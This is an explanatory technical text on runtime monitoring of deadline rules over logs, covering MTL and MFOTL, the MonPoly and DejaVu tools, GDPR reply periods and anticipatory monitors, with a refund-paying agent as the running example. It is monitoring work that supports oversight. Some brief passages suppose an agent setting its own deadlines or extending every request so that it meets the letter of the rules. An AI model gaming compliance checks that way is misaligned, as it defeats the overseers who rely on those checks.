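When an agent handles one chat or one task, its run has a last event. Amjad and colleagues distinguish this case from seeing only a finite part of an endless run. Once the run is over, it has no possible continuations, so every rule is either kept or violated, and the verdicts "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" become final. According to Amara and colleagues, this is why the question of which rules a monitor can settle does not arise for earlier monitors that interpret timed rules over finite runs.

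If the refund log is complete at hour 50, the agent has kept the rule without a deadline, since Ana and Ben have both received a full payment, but it has violated the 48-hour rule. If the session had instead closed at hour 30, then on a strict reading the agent would have violated both rules, because Ana would be unpaid and nothing more could happen, even though the agent had 18 hours left.

That verdict is reasonable if closing the session removes the agent's last chance to pay, perhaps because its access to the payment system ends too. But it is wrong if a new session takes over the refund in the morning, because the log at hour 30 is then only a prefix of a longer run. The next session's monitor must carry over R17 with its original deadline, or it will never report a miss. The log file looks the same in either case, so the operator has to specify whether the end of the log is also the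 end of the run.

### Silence and clock ticks

A monitor that gets the time only from the events it reads has the same weakness as the timed contract automaton without timeouts. It reports Ana's missed refund two hours late, and if events stop arriving, it reports nothing. A crashed agent logs no events, so the monitor fails when the agent is most likely to miss deadlines.

Grosen and colleagues deal with this by making the current time a separate input. In one example, *a* must happen within 10 time units and *b* must not happen within 20. The log contains *a* at time 3 and an irrelevant *c* at time 7. At time 7 the verdict is unsettled, because *b* could still occur too early. At time 22 the log is unchanged, but the verdict is "kept". Similarly, if the log ends with Ana's 60 euros, R17 is unsettled at hour 47 and violated at hour 49.

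A running system needs a source of time, so a timer commonly adds clock ticks, like those in the event-calculus rules for refunds, to the log at regular intervals. If the ticks come every hour on the hour and an agent misses a deadline at 14:20, the monitor doesn't report it until 15:00, 40 minutes late. The delay can be as long as the interval between ticks.

Shorter intervals between ticks reduce the delay but add work. Over fifty hours, hourly ticks add 50 entries to the five real events in the refund log, ticks every minute add 3,000, and ticks every second add 180,000. A simple monitor would also compare the time with every open deadline at each tick.

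Ticks can change what a rule means. In many timed logics, the log is a sequence of events, and a tick counts as an event. If a rule requires the event right after an approval to be a message to the customer, a tick between the two violates the rule. Whoever writes the rule has to make the monitor skip ticks.

If a payment at exactly hour 48 counts as on time, the monitor can't report a missed deadline at the hour-48 tick, because a payment with the same timestamp may follow the tick in the log. It has to wait for a later tick. Even then, the record of an earlier payment may not have reached the log, because a tick marks only the time.

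A method that needs fewer checks is to calculate when the passage of time without new events could settle the verdict, and to check the monitor again then. Grosen and colleagues show how to compute this waiting time with simple operations when the rule is written as a timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks. For R17, the waiting time at hour 0 is 48 hours. Ben's approval, Ben's payment and Ana's 60 euros don't change when it ends, so a single alarm at hour 48 replaces 48 hourly ticks. R18 has its own alarm at hour 58, which Ben's payment at hour 20 cancels.

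They also attach two lower bounds to the unsettled verdict, one on the time until it could become "kept" and one on the time until it could become "violated". If *b* must occur between times 20 and 40, and only an irrelevant event has occurred, at time 5.1, then "kept" is at least 14.9 time units away and "violated" at least 34.9. For R17 at hour 47, the bounds are zero, since the agent could pay at once, and one hour. Computing these bounds takes more work than setting an alarm because the program must consider possible future events as well as the case where none occurs.

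### Which timed rules are monitorable

An operator would like to know before installing a monitor whether it can ever report anything. Researchers call a rule monitorable if it can, but they disagree about how much to require. For rules with time limits, the first results on this question date only from 2025. Grosen and colleagues use two definitions:

- A rule is weakly monitorable if at least one possible log settles it.
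- A rule is strongly monitorable if every possible log has a continuation that settles it.

"The event *a* eventually happens" is strongly monitorable, because *a* can always come next. "If the first event is *a*, then *a* must keep recurring forever" is only weakly monitorable. The rule is kept at once if the first event is something else, but if it is *a*, the verdict is never settled. Without the first-event condition, the rule is not monitorable in either sense. The 48-hour refund rule is strongly monitorable, because any log could continue with an approval and two days without payment, which would break the rule.

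Amara and colleagues require more. In their definition, a rule is monitorable only if some monitor never gives a wrong verdict and also detects every violation or every satisfaction. The 48-hour rule passes, since a monitor can detect every miss. To see how the definitions come apart, suppose the shop also wants receipts, and requires that every approval is followed within 48 hours by a payment that is eventually followed by a receipt:

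> □(approve → ◇[0,48](pay ∧ ◇ receipt))

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", within any limits given in brackets. This rule is strongly monitorable because a monitor would report a violation if the agent left an approval unpaid for two days. But if the agent pays on time and never sends a receipt, it violates the rule and no log will ever show it. No log can confirm compliance either. The rule therefore fails the stricter definition, as Amara and colleagues prove for a rule of the same form.

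The stricter definition is more useful to an operator, who wants to know which breaches the monitor will catch, not just whether it could catch one. Giving the receipt its own time limit, say 24 hours, solves the problem here.

Amara and colleagues also provide a test that needs only the text of the rule. It applies to metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". If the only operators without a limit are forms of "always", a monitor can detect every violation. If the only ones without a limit are forms of "eventually", it can detect every satisfaction, and if every operator has a limit, it can do both. A negation turns "always" into "eventually" and vice versa, so the test counts the negations in front of each operator. How deeply the operators are nested doesn't matter. "Next" needs no limit, because an endless run always has a next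 event. A rule that passes the test is monitorable, but a rule that fails it may be monitorable too.

All this assumes that time keeps advancing. If the log receives events at hours 47.5, 47.75, 47.875 and so on, with each gap half as long as the one before, infinitely many events occur and hour 48 never comes. If none of them is a full payment to Ana, the run as a whole violates the 48-hour rule, but no prefix shows it, because the agent always has a little time left. Amara and colleagues exclude such runs by requiring that timestamps eventually exceed every number. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Srivathsan and Vishwanath, 2026) calls runs that meet this requirement non-Zeno. No real system could produce the excluded runs, so the assumption is harmless as a statement about time.

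This assumption is less harmless when applied to logs, because it also implies that some event will follow every deadline. The monitors of Amara and colleagues need that event because, although their clocks advance as time passes, they reach a verdict only when they read another event. If the agent crashes at hour 47 and the log stops, the guarantee no longer applies. Regular clock ticks restore it by ensuring that there is always another event.

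Grosen and colleagues prove that a program can decide whether a timed rule is monitorable if the rule is a deterministic timed automaton, in which the log always leads to exactly one state. For nondeterministic timed automata, which may allow several next states, they prove that no program can decide this for every rule. Nor can any program compute the three-valued verdict from every such automaton. To report "kept" before the first event, for example, a program would have to establish that every possible run satisfies the rule, which is known to be undecidable.

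The program can compute the verdict if it also has an automaton for the negation of the rule. Any rule written in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a restricted form of MTL, can be translated into an automaton, and so can its negation. MITL requires time limits to be intervals rather than single instants, so it allows "within 48 hours" but not "exactly 48 hours later".

Amara and colleagues can monitor all of MTL because they don't require the earliest possible verdict. In the example of the two managers with incompatible rules, the earliest possible verdict is a violation at hour 0, but such a monitor might not report it until one of the rules fails by itself.

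These results assume a fixed, finite list of event types, such as "approval" and "payment". Under that assumption, a monitor for "payment within 48 hours" needs very little memory. Any payment settles every open approval, so the monitor only has to store the time of the oldest one. But this is the monitor that accepted Ben's 80 euros as settling Ana's refund. A monitor that distinguishes their refunds has to store each open refund separately.

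## Rules about particular people, records and amounts

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) lets an operator write a rule that ties each payment to its own refund. It has time limits like those of MTL, plus variables for data values such as customers and amounts. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm for checking such rules against a growing log. The MonPoly tool implements this algorithm.

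### The refund rule in MFOTL

An MFOTL rule starts from predicates. A predicate names a kind of event and lists its values, so approved(R17, Ana, 80) is true at hour 0 of the refund log and false at every other entry. With variables in place of the values, approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) matches any approval, and a monitor can collect the values that make it true. The rest of the language builds larger formulas out of predicates:

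| Notation | Meaning at a given entry in the log |
|---|---|
| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ → ψ | not φ; φ and ψ; if φ then ψ |
| ∃*x*. φ, ∀*x*. φ | φ is true for some value of *x*; for every value of *x* |
| φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at this or a later entry, *a* to *b* time units away, and φ is true at every entry from this one until then |
| φ S[*a*,*b*] ψ ("since") | ψ is true at this or an earlier entry, *a* to *b* time units back, and φ is true at every entry after it, up to this one |

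Two further operators, "previous" and "next", refer to the neighbouring entry. The familiar diamond and box are abbreviations: ◇φ is short for "true U φ", and □φ for ¬◇¬φ. The refund rule then reads:

> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) → ◇[0,48] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)

Whenever the log records an approval of refund *r* for customer *c* and amount *a*, it must also record a payment with the same three values at most 48 hours later. The 48 hours start at the approval entry, so each refund has its own deadline. A payment at exactly hour 48 is on time in this version. The 2008 paper uses whole-number timestamps and excludes the upper end of an interval, so in its notation this limit would be [0,49).

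The variables *r*, *c* and *a* appear in both the approval and the payment, so the payment must have the same values as the approval. At hour 0, these values can only be R17, Ana and 80, because that entry contains no other approval. The rule then requires an entry paid(R17, Ana, 80) by hour 48, but the log has no such entry.

Small changes to the variables change what the rule requires. If the right-hand side were ◇[0,48] ∃*b*. paid(*r*, *c*, *b*), any payment on R17 would satisfy the rule, including the 60 euros. Adding the condition that *b* is at least *a* would rule out the 60 euros but allow an overpayment.

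### How MonPoly finds the missing payment

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe the version of the algorithm that MonPoly runs. It works in four steps.

1. Negate the rule. The monitor searches for counterexamples, which here are the values that satisfy approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ¬◇[0,48] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*).
2. Store each event's values as rows in tables, one table for approvals and one for payments.
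3. Wait until the window has closed. For an approval at hour 0, this happens when the monitor reads an entry with a timestamp later than hour 48. It can then list every payment that falls within the window.
4. Compare the tables. Any approval without a matching row among those payments is a violation, and the monitor outputs its values.

Once the window has closed, the temporal part of the rule is another table, so the last step is an ordinary database query. The tables for the refund trace change as follows.

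| Hour | Approvals waiting for a check | Payments stored | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (R17, Ana, 80) | none | none |
| 10 | (R17, Ana, 80), (R18, Ben, 80) | none | none |
| 20 | (R17, Ana, 80), (R18, Ben, 80) | (R18, Ben, 80) | none |
| 47 | (R17, Ana, 80), (R18, Ben, 80) | (R18, Ben, 80), (R17, Ana, 60) | none |
| 50 | (R18, Ben, 80) | (R18, Ben, 80), (R17, Ana, 60), (R17, Ana, 80) | (R17, Ana, 80) |

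The payment at hour 50 triggers the check of Ana's window but falls outside it. Two payments fall inside the window, Ben's 80 euros and Ana's 60, and neither matches (R17, Ana, 80), so the monitor reports a miss. If the log had included regular clock ticks, the monitor would have reported the miss at the first tick after hour 48.

MonPoly prints the violating values with the timestamp of the log entry where the rule fails. For R17, that entry is the approval, so the report gives the time as hour 0. An operator who looks up hour 0 in the log will find a normal approval and has to add 48 hours to find the missed deadline.

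The algorithm still hasn't checked Ben's refund, R18, 30 hours after he got his money, because it doesn't use the payment to settle the check early. It waits for an entry later than hour 58, then finds the row in both tables and outputs nothing. No output can therefore mean either that the agent paid or that the window is still open. An operator who wants a list of open refunds can give MonPoly a different formula, ¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) S approved(*r*, *c*, *a*), which is satisfied at any entry by the refunds not yet paid.

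When MonPoly reads a finished file, it adds an artificial last entry with the largest possible timestamp, which closes all the windows. MonPoly therefore treats the end of the log as the end of the run. If the shop checked a log saved at hour 30, MonPoly would report R17 as missed. A command-line option turns off this extra entry.

The bookkeeping is intricate enough that a programming mistake could produce wrong verdicts for years before anyone noticed. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) therefore presented a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm with a computer-checked proof that its verdicts are correct. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) then compared the verified program with unverified monitors on the same inputs and found discrepancies.

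### Rules that MonPoly rejects

MonPoly stores its intermediate results in finite tables, so it accepts only formulas that keep them finite. For example, every future time window must have an upper limit. The rule "the agent eventually pays every approved refund" has no such limit, so its window never closes and the monitor never compares the tables. For a complete log, Basin and colleagues suggest replacing "eventually" with a time limit longer than the log, but they warn that the new rule is not always equivalent to the original.

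The other restriction concerns variables, because ¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) on its own is true of infinitely many combinations of values, including payments to customers who don't exist. The negated refund rule is acceptable because approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) first supplies a finite list of rows, and the monitor only has to remove the ones with a payment.

It is easy to break this restriction by accident. Suppose the log also records who made each payment, the agent or a human colleague, as paid(*e*, *r*, *c*, *a*), and the shop doesn't mind who it is. A natural first attempt at the negated rule is approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ¬◇[0,48] paid(*e*, *r*, *c*, *a*). If nobody pays Ana, then every conceivable *e* satisfies this formula, so the table of violations would be infinite. The formula also has the wrong meaning, since it would count Ben's refund as a violation by everyone who didn't pay him. The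 correct version puts the payer inside the window:

> approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ¬◇[0,48] ∃*e*. paid(*e*, *r*, *c*, *a*)

Basin and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which some manager must approve each published report within six days. MonPoly can't rewrite this rule into a form it accepts, so a person must. However, MonPoly can check a formula before monitoring starts and point to the part that causes the problem.

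These limits come from using finite tables. The 2008 algorithm also has a more general form that represents infinite sets of values by finite automata and needs no restrictions on negation or quantifiers, but it runs much more slowly. The monitor in *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime* falls back on searching the whole stored log for the parts of a rule that don't suit stored tables, which include several requirements in two US privacy laws on health and financial data. The operator then has to keep the log.

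MonPoly extends MFOTL with sums, counts and averages, which the shop would need to ban overpaying. In the trace, Ana receives 140 euros on a refund of 80, and a rule that adds up the payments for each refund would catch this at hour 50. However, MFOTL works with sets, which contain each item only once. If the agent had paid Ana 80 euros twice, a sum that ignored this would merge the two identical payments and come to 80. The rule should therefore include each payment's position in the log, which a built-in MonPoly predicate provides, so that the two payments count as different items.

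For the refund rule, memory depends mostly on how many approvals and payments occur in 48 hours. A monitor for a shop that approves and pays 1,000 refunds a day would store about 2,000 approvals and 2,000 payments, however long it had been running. The overpayment rule has no time limit, so its monitor needs every payment the shop has ever made. For the finite-table version, Basin and colleagues prove that the number of stored rows is at most a polynomial function of the number of distinct values in the log so far. This bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the run, but it still rises over time because every new refund number is a new value. The proof also assumes a limit on how many consecutive entries can share a timestamp, since time windows close only when the timestamps advance.

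### Monitors that look only backwards

DejaVu, a monitor by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, accepts only rules about the past, so it can give a verdict at every event without waiting for a time window to close. It assigns each new value a binary number and represents sets of values with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs for yes-or-no functions of bits. A BDD can represent "every value except these" as easily as a short list, so negation causes less trouble than it does with tables. *Runtime verification: From propositional to first-order temporal logic* presents the BDD technique as a solution to monitoring with data, which it calls drastically more challenging than monitoring without data.

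The refund rule looks forward and needs rewording for a past-only monitor. The obvious rewording looks for refunds that have been unpaid for more than 48 hours:

> ¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) S[49,∞) approved(*r*, *c*, *a*)

On the refund trace, this finds nothing. At hour 47 R17 isn't overdue yet, and at hour 50 the agent has just paid it, so it no longer counts as unpaid. The late payment conceals its own lateness. A clock tick at hour 49 would expose the miss. Without ticks, the rule has to look at the situation just before each event:

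> ●(¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) S approved(*r*, *c*, *a*)) ∧ ◆[49,∞) approved(*r*, *c*, *a*)

The filled circle means "at the previous entry" and the filled diamond "at this or some earlier entry". At hour 50, R17 was still unpaid at the previous entry and its approval is 50 hours old, so the rule catches it. (The original DejaVu had no time limits, and a later version added them. MonPoly accepts past-time rules of this kind as well.)

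With bounded windows, the main drawback of a rule that refers to future events is that the monitor has to wait. Using only past events avoids this, but mainly at the expense of making the rule harder to write correctly. As of Basin and colleagues' 2008 paper, it was an open question whether every MFOTL rule with bounded future windows has a past-only equivalent.

### MonPoly on large logs

In a study with Google, researchers ran MonPoly over more than 26 billion logged events from a two-year period. They split the logs into slices and monitored the slices in parallel. They were auditing the logs after the fact, which is easier than keeping up with a live system.

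In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues applied MonPoly to a distributed platform that runs about 150,000 applications, some of which manage financial assets. The platform's more than 1,200 machines together write about 1,500 log entries a second, or over 400 gigabytes a day. The researchers wrote eight policies, the simplest of which requires that no active machine logs a critical error. The largest contains 1,098 logical operators when written out in full. It compares how often each machine writes certain log entries with the median for its group, to catch faults before they cause a failure.

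All eight policies could run on logs from test systems, but only four could run on the production logs. The other four needed detailed entries that the production machines leave out to save capacity. MonPoly kept up with the live stream on two of the four policies that could run in production, but built up a backlog on more complex ones. For a duty with a deadline, a backlog would mean that alarms come later and later. The shop with 1,000 refunds a day produces about 2,000 relevant events a day, fewer than the Internet Computer logs in two seconds, so an operator of one such agent is unlikely to reach this limit.

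The researchers found more kinds of real bugs while developing the policies than while running the finished versions. In most cases, the logs also didn't contain enough information for the intended policy. The engineers extended the log messages where they could, but the researchers had to abandon some policies because the information couldn't be added. According to *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), nobody had yet attempted a study of this size with legal rules.

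### Deadlines that depend on the data

The 48 in the refund rule is a constant, as MFOTL requires, so the rule can't use ◇[0,*h*] with *h* taken from the approval event. But many real deadlines vary with the customer, the contract or the situation.

If there are only a few possible limits, the operator can write one rule for each. Suppose premium customers must get their refunds within 24 hours and everyone else within 48:

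> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ premium(*c*) → ◇[0,24] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ¬premium(*c*) → ◇[0,48] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)

Here premium(*c*) must be true at the entry that records the approval. If the log records only when customers join and leave the scheme, the operator can use ¬left(*c*) S joined(*c*) instead.

These two rules should stay separate because the 2008 algorithm evaluates an entry only after it has filled the tables for every temporal part of the formula. A combined rule would therefore wait 48 hours even for premium customers. If Ana were a premium customer, the separate rule would report her refund at hour 47, when the first entry after her deadline occurs, while the combined rule would report it at hour 50.

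This method breaks down if supervisors can set any deadline they like. The operator can then have the software that writes the log calculate the deadline as a point in time, *d*, and store it in the approval event. Ana's approval becomes approved(R17, Ana, 80, 48). MonPoly has a built-in predicate, ts(*t*), for the timestamp of the current entry, so this formula finds the violations:

> ●(¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) S approved(*r*, *c*, *a*, *d*)) ∧ ts(*t*) ∧ *d* < *t*

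At hour 50, *t* is 50, *d* is 48 and R17 was unpaid at the previous entry, so the monitor reports R17. If the agent never paid, the monitor would report R17 again at every later entry, and the operator may want to filter out the repeats. The rule compares two numbers, so the logic no longer needs a time limit. The monitor does not check *d*, so an error in calculating it leads to a wrong verdict. It would also be unwise to let the agent supply its own deadlines.

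Some logics treat time as a variable. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) use one in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*. A rule can call the time of a request τ and the time of the reply τ′, then require that τ′ is at most τ + 30. A limit from the data could replace the 30. They designed their algorithm for audits after the fact, but say it can also monitor policies at run time if those policies have no subjective terms or future obligations. This condition excludes the refund rule.

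### A deadline set by an approaching vehicle

*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) covers a case in which every request has a different deadline. An emergency vehicle approaches a junction and asks a roadside computer for a green light. The answer is useful only until the vehicle arrives, so the time available is its distance from the junction divided by its speed. At 150 metres and 50 km/h this is 10.8 seconds, and at 20 metres and 110 km/h it is about 0.65 seconds.

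The roadside computer also has to establish that nobody has tampered with its own software. It does so by attestation, in which a machine produces evidence of what it is running and a verifier checks that evidence against a policy. The verifier renews the evidence at regular intervals, every 2 seconds in this set-up, so at any given request it may already be out of date. Write *D* for the time available and *F* for the greatest acceptable age of the evidence. The computer may grant the request only if three conditions hold:

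- The evidence passes the integrity check.
- The time from the request to the decision is at most *D*.
- The time from the evidence to the decision is at most *F*.

Unlike an ordinary yes-or-no gate, this contract has four outcomes: permit, deny for failed integrity, deny for stale evidence, and deny for lateness. If more than one condition fails, the outcome is the first applicable denial in that order.

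The choice of *F* affects which outcomes can occur. Nikou and colleagues set *F* equal to *D*, on the principle that a decision shouldn't rest on evidence older than the time available. But periodic evidence always dates from before the request, so a decision made more than *D* after the request is also made more than *F* after the evidence. The contract therefore reports it as stale, never as late. An operator reading such a log would look for the fault in the evidence cycle even when the real problem was a slow decision.

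In the experiment, a driving simulator supplied the vehicle's position and speed. Everything else was real hardware, with a microcontroller as the vehicle's on-board unit and a Linux computer with a security chip as the roadside unit. In 50 trials without other network traffic, the whole exchange took 423 milliseconds on average and 624 at most, and 95 per cent of trials took about 559 or less. Nikou and colleagues then examined 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, and called a combination feasible if at least 95 per cent of the measured times would satisfy the contract.

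| Evidence renewed every | Decision times | Feasible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | as measured | 54 of 60 |
| 2 seconds (as configured) | as measured | 46 of 60 |
| 10 seconds (the most the verifier tolerates) | as measured | 24 of 60 |
| 2 seconds | five times as long | 27 of 60 |

A model that ignored the attestation would have classified all 60 as feasible. The renewal interval matters about as much as a fivefold slowdown, and an operator can change it in a configuration file. The same calculation gives the minimum distance at which the vehicle must make its request as *v* × (0.559 + φ*T*), where *v* is the speed, *T* is the renewal interval, φ is the age of the evidence as a fraction of *T*, and times are in seconds. At 110 km/h, that distance is 17 metres if the evidence has just been renewed, 78 metres if it is 2 seconds old and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old.

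These figures come from a small pilot on one platform. Nikou and colleagues calculated the age of the evidence from the configured interval because the verifier's timestamps were too coarse to measure it. The average time rose by 27 per cent under heavy network traffic, but they ran only seven such trials, enough to show that traffic slows the exchange but not by how much. They tested two cases on the hardware itself, an unregistered vehicle unit and a modified file on the roadside computer. The existing yes-or-no gate refused both, and the researchers assigned the contract's outcomes afterwards from the records. They calculated the "stale" cases, and no decision in the 50 trials would have been late at any of the 60 combinations. The deadlines are also generous, because a real traffic signal needs time to change after the decision.

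The time limit in this contract is not a constant, so MFOTL can't express it directly. Nikou and colleagues use the second remedy, calculating the absolute deadline outside the monitor and recording it in the request event. They didn't cross-check the results with MonPoly or another temporal-logic engine, on the grounds that the obligation had become arithmetic on recorded values plus a condition on their order. An engine would then have tested their encoding of the contract rather than the contract itself.

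That is reasonable for their experiment, in which every request got a decision with a timestamp to compare. It works less well for refunds, because an agent that doesn't pay leaves no payment time to use in the arithmetic. Mistakes are also likely in the encoding, as the past-time rule that missed Ana's late payment shows, so the encoding would be worth testing.

### The GDPR's reply period

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, translated parts of the regulation into MFOTL and used MonPoly to find actual violations in an industrial log. Their simplified rule for access requests, in MonPoly's notation, is:

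> ds_access_request(dsid) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(dsid)

The only variable, dsid, identifies the person, so if someone makes two requests a week apart, one reply after the second request settles both. Similarly, one payment would settle two of Ana's refunds if the log left out the refund number. Adding a request number *q* to both the request and reply events solves this.

The time limit is more difficult because, unlike the emergency vehicle's deadline, it can change after the obligation has begun. Under Article 12(3), the organisation must reply within one month of receiving the request. It may extend this by two further months where necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension, and the reasons for it, within the first month.

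Separate cases handle the extension well. If a month is taken as 30 days for the moment, there are only two limits, and the requirement becomes:

> request(*q*) → ◇[0,30d] reply(*q*) ∨ (◇[0,30d] extend(*q*) ∧ ◇[0,90d] reply(*q*))

This formula is correct, but MonPoly would wait 90 days before reporting any miss, even if the organisation had ignored the request completely. Two shorter rules are together equivalent to it:

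> request(*q*) → ◇[0,30d] (reply(*q*) ∨ extend(*q*))
>
> request(*q*) → ◇[0,90d] reply(*q*)

They are equivalent because a reply within 30 days is also a reply within 90. An ignored request can now be detected after 30 days using the first rule, and only the second rule requires a longer wait.

Constants fail on the calendar. A month runs to the same date in the next month, so it lasts between 28 and 31 days, and three months last between 89 and 92. The rules with 30 and 90 days can then err in both directions:

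| Request received | What the organisation did | Correct verdict | Verdict with 30 and 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | replied on 11 March (day 29) | one day late | on time |
| 10 March 2026 | gave notice of an extension on 8 April, replied on 9 June (day 91) | on time | late |

It is simpler for an operator to let a calendar program work out the dates than to write a case for each length of month. EU rules also move a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day, which adds more possible lengths, and public holidays differ by country.

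A single deadline field isn't enough, however, because nobody knows on the day of the request whether the organisation will extend the period. The log can instead carry two dates that are already certain: *d*, the end of the first month, and *m*, the end of the third. For the request of 10 March these are 10 April and 10 June. The two rules then become searches for overdue requests:

> ●(¬(reply(*q*) ∨ extend(*q*)) S request(*q*, *d*, *m*)) ∧ ts(*t*) ∧ *d* < *t*
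>
> ●(¬reply(*q*) S request(*q*, *d*, *m*)) ∧ ts(*t*) ∧ *m* < *t*

These give the correct verdict in both rows of the table. They also stop an agent from granting itself a longer extension than the law allows, because the notice of extension doesn't contain a new deadline. If the organisation promises the person a date earlier than *m*, that promise is a separate obligation and needs its own field.

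Neither remedy covers the whole article, which also requires a reply "without undue delay" and allows an extension only where the number or complexity of the requests makes one necessary. Garg and colleagues meet the same difficulty in a policy that requires a reply at the earliest feasible time and in any case within 30 days. They mark feasibility as a subjective predicate for a human auditor to judge, and check the 30-day limit by program. An agent that extends the deadline for every request within a week of receiving it, and replies just before the end of the third month, would satisfy both of the GDPR rules here. Only a person who read the agent's reasons could judge whether the extensions and delays were justified.

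## Recognising a missed deadline before it passes

Suppose bank transfers take at least six hours, and the shop's 48-hour limit applies to the money's arrival. The refund log then records when payments arrive, and another log records when each transfer begins. Ana's 80 euros left the shop at hour 44 and arrived at hour 50. Once hour 42 had passed without a full transfer under way, she couldn't have her money by hour 48, whatever the agent did next. A monitor could have reported the miss almost six hours before the deadline.

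MonPoly would not report the violation until the first log entry after hour 48. An anticipatory monitor reports a violation as soon as no possible continuation of the log complies with the rule. This is the verdict on all continuations described earlier, and it is hard to compute because there are infinitely many of them. The verdict also depends on which continuations count as possible. If every sequence of events counted, 80 euros could reach Ana at hour 43 without a transfer having begun, and the verdict would stay unsettled until hour 48. The monitor therefore needs the six-hour minimum as well as the rule.

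If an agent that has ignored a refund for 40 hours usually misses the deadline, a miss is likely at hour 40 but not certain, because the agent can still pay. Alamdari and colleagues use "predictive" and "anticipatory" interchangeably for a monitor that outputs a probability, whereas Gianola and colleagues call a monitor anticipatory only if it reasons about every continuation. Here, "anticipatory" has the stricter meaning.

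### A ticket the agent can no longer choose

Sometimes the rule and the data are enough to make an outcome impossible, with no extra knowledge about the system. Gianola and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest ticket to a particular concert. A marketplace offers it one ticket at a time, and it keeps one ticket bookmarked. At each offer it must do one of two things:

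- If the offer is for the right concert, and is cheaper than the bookmarked ticket or nothing is bookmarked yet, bookmark the offer.
- Otherwise, keep the present bookmark.

In their notation, *t* is the ticket on offer, *b* is the bookmarked ticket and ◁*b* is the ticket that was bookmarked one step earlier. The first instruction becomes:

> con(*t*) = myc ∧ (◁*b* = undef ∨ price(*t*) < price(◁*b*)) → *b* = *t*

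Here con and price look up a ticket's concert and price, as in a database table. The concert the buyer wants is myc, and undef means no ticket.

Now suppose the buyer also wants to know whether the agent will end up with one particular ticket, t123, which costs 100 euros. The extra requirement is that *b* = t123 from some step onwards, which in a finite run just means at the last step. With some invented offers, the verdicts on the whole rule are:

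| Step | Offer | Bookmark afterwards | Verdict from the log so far | Anticipatory verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | currently violated | currently violated |
| 2 | 120 euros | 120 euros | currently violated | currently violated |
| 3 | 60 euros, wrong concert | 120 euros | currently violated | currently violated |
| 4 | 95 euros | 95 euros | currently violated | permanently violated |

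From step 4 the agent can only move to tickets cheaper than 95 euros, so it can never choose t123 without breaking its instructions. A monitor that checks only the log so far would not report this until the run ended.

The verdict depends on small details of the rule. Gianola and colleagues assume that the agent keeps its bookmark when an offer has the same price. If the formula did not specify this, another offer at 95 euros would allow any bookmark, including t123, so the violation would no longer be certain.

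### Working backwards from the end of the run

The rule is written in a temporal logic for finite runs whose basic statements are conditions on data. Gianola and colleagues use an automaton for the order of events and a solver for the data. The solver is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Their method has five steps.

1. Translate the rule into an automaton. Each state represents what the rule still requires, and each transition has data conditions, such as "the offer is cheaper than the previous bookmark". Every log leads to exactly one state.
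2. Start from the accepting states, in which a run may end with the rule satisfied, and go back one transition. The solver works out what must be true of the *present* values for some *next* values to meet the transition's conditions.
3. Repeat this from each new condition until no new ones appear. Every state then has a condition under which the run can still end well.
4. Do the same from the non-accepting states, to find when the run can still end badly.
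5. At run time, find the current state and check its conditions against the current values. If the rule is not satisfied now and the run can't end well, the rule is permanently violated. If it is satisfied now and the run can't end badly, it is permanently satisfied.

In the ticket example, consider a run that has followed the instructions so far and has one step left. The agent can finish with t123 if it has already bookmarked that ticket, or if t123 is for the right concert and would replace the present bookmark:

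> *b* = t123 ∨ (con(t123) = myc ∧ (*b* = undef ∨ price(t123) < price(*b*)))

Going back another step adds no new condition. The agent might bookmark another ticket in between, but that ticket would have to be cheaper than the present one and more expensive than t123, so t123 would still have to be cheaper than the present one. The search therefore stops, and checking infinitely many continuations reduces to checking whether 100 is less than 95.

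Continuations may contain tickets that the agent has not yet seen, so the solver has to allow for new ones at any price, but facts about known tickets stay fixed. If sellers could change their prices, t123 might drop to 90 euros and the early verdict would be wrong. Gianola and colleagues leave handling data that changes during a run to future work.

### Rules without a guaranteed answer

For some rules, step 3 never finishes. Suppose a counter goes down by one at each step and must be exactly zero when the run ends. Working backwards, the solver finds that the counter must be 0, or 1, or 2, and so on, adding a new condition each time. A person can see the pattern, but no program can do so for every rule. Two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero are enough to imitate any computer program, so a rule can describe such a program's steps and require that it eventually stops.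 A monitor that always reached the right verdict could tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible, so the general monitoring problem is undecidable.

Gianola and colleagues prove that their method always finishes for four classes of rules:

- **Lookups without arithmetic**, as long as they never lead back to the same kind of item. Looking up a ticket's concert is fine, but looking up an employee's manager is not, because the manager is also an employee.
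- **The same lookups plus comparisons of numbers**, but no addition. The ticket rule is in this class.
- **Lookups that do lead back**, if they can produce only a limited number of different results.
- **Rules with bounded lookback**, for which the verdict depends on a limited number of earlier steps. The ticket rule is not in this class, because it may have to compare the prices of any number of tickets.

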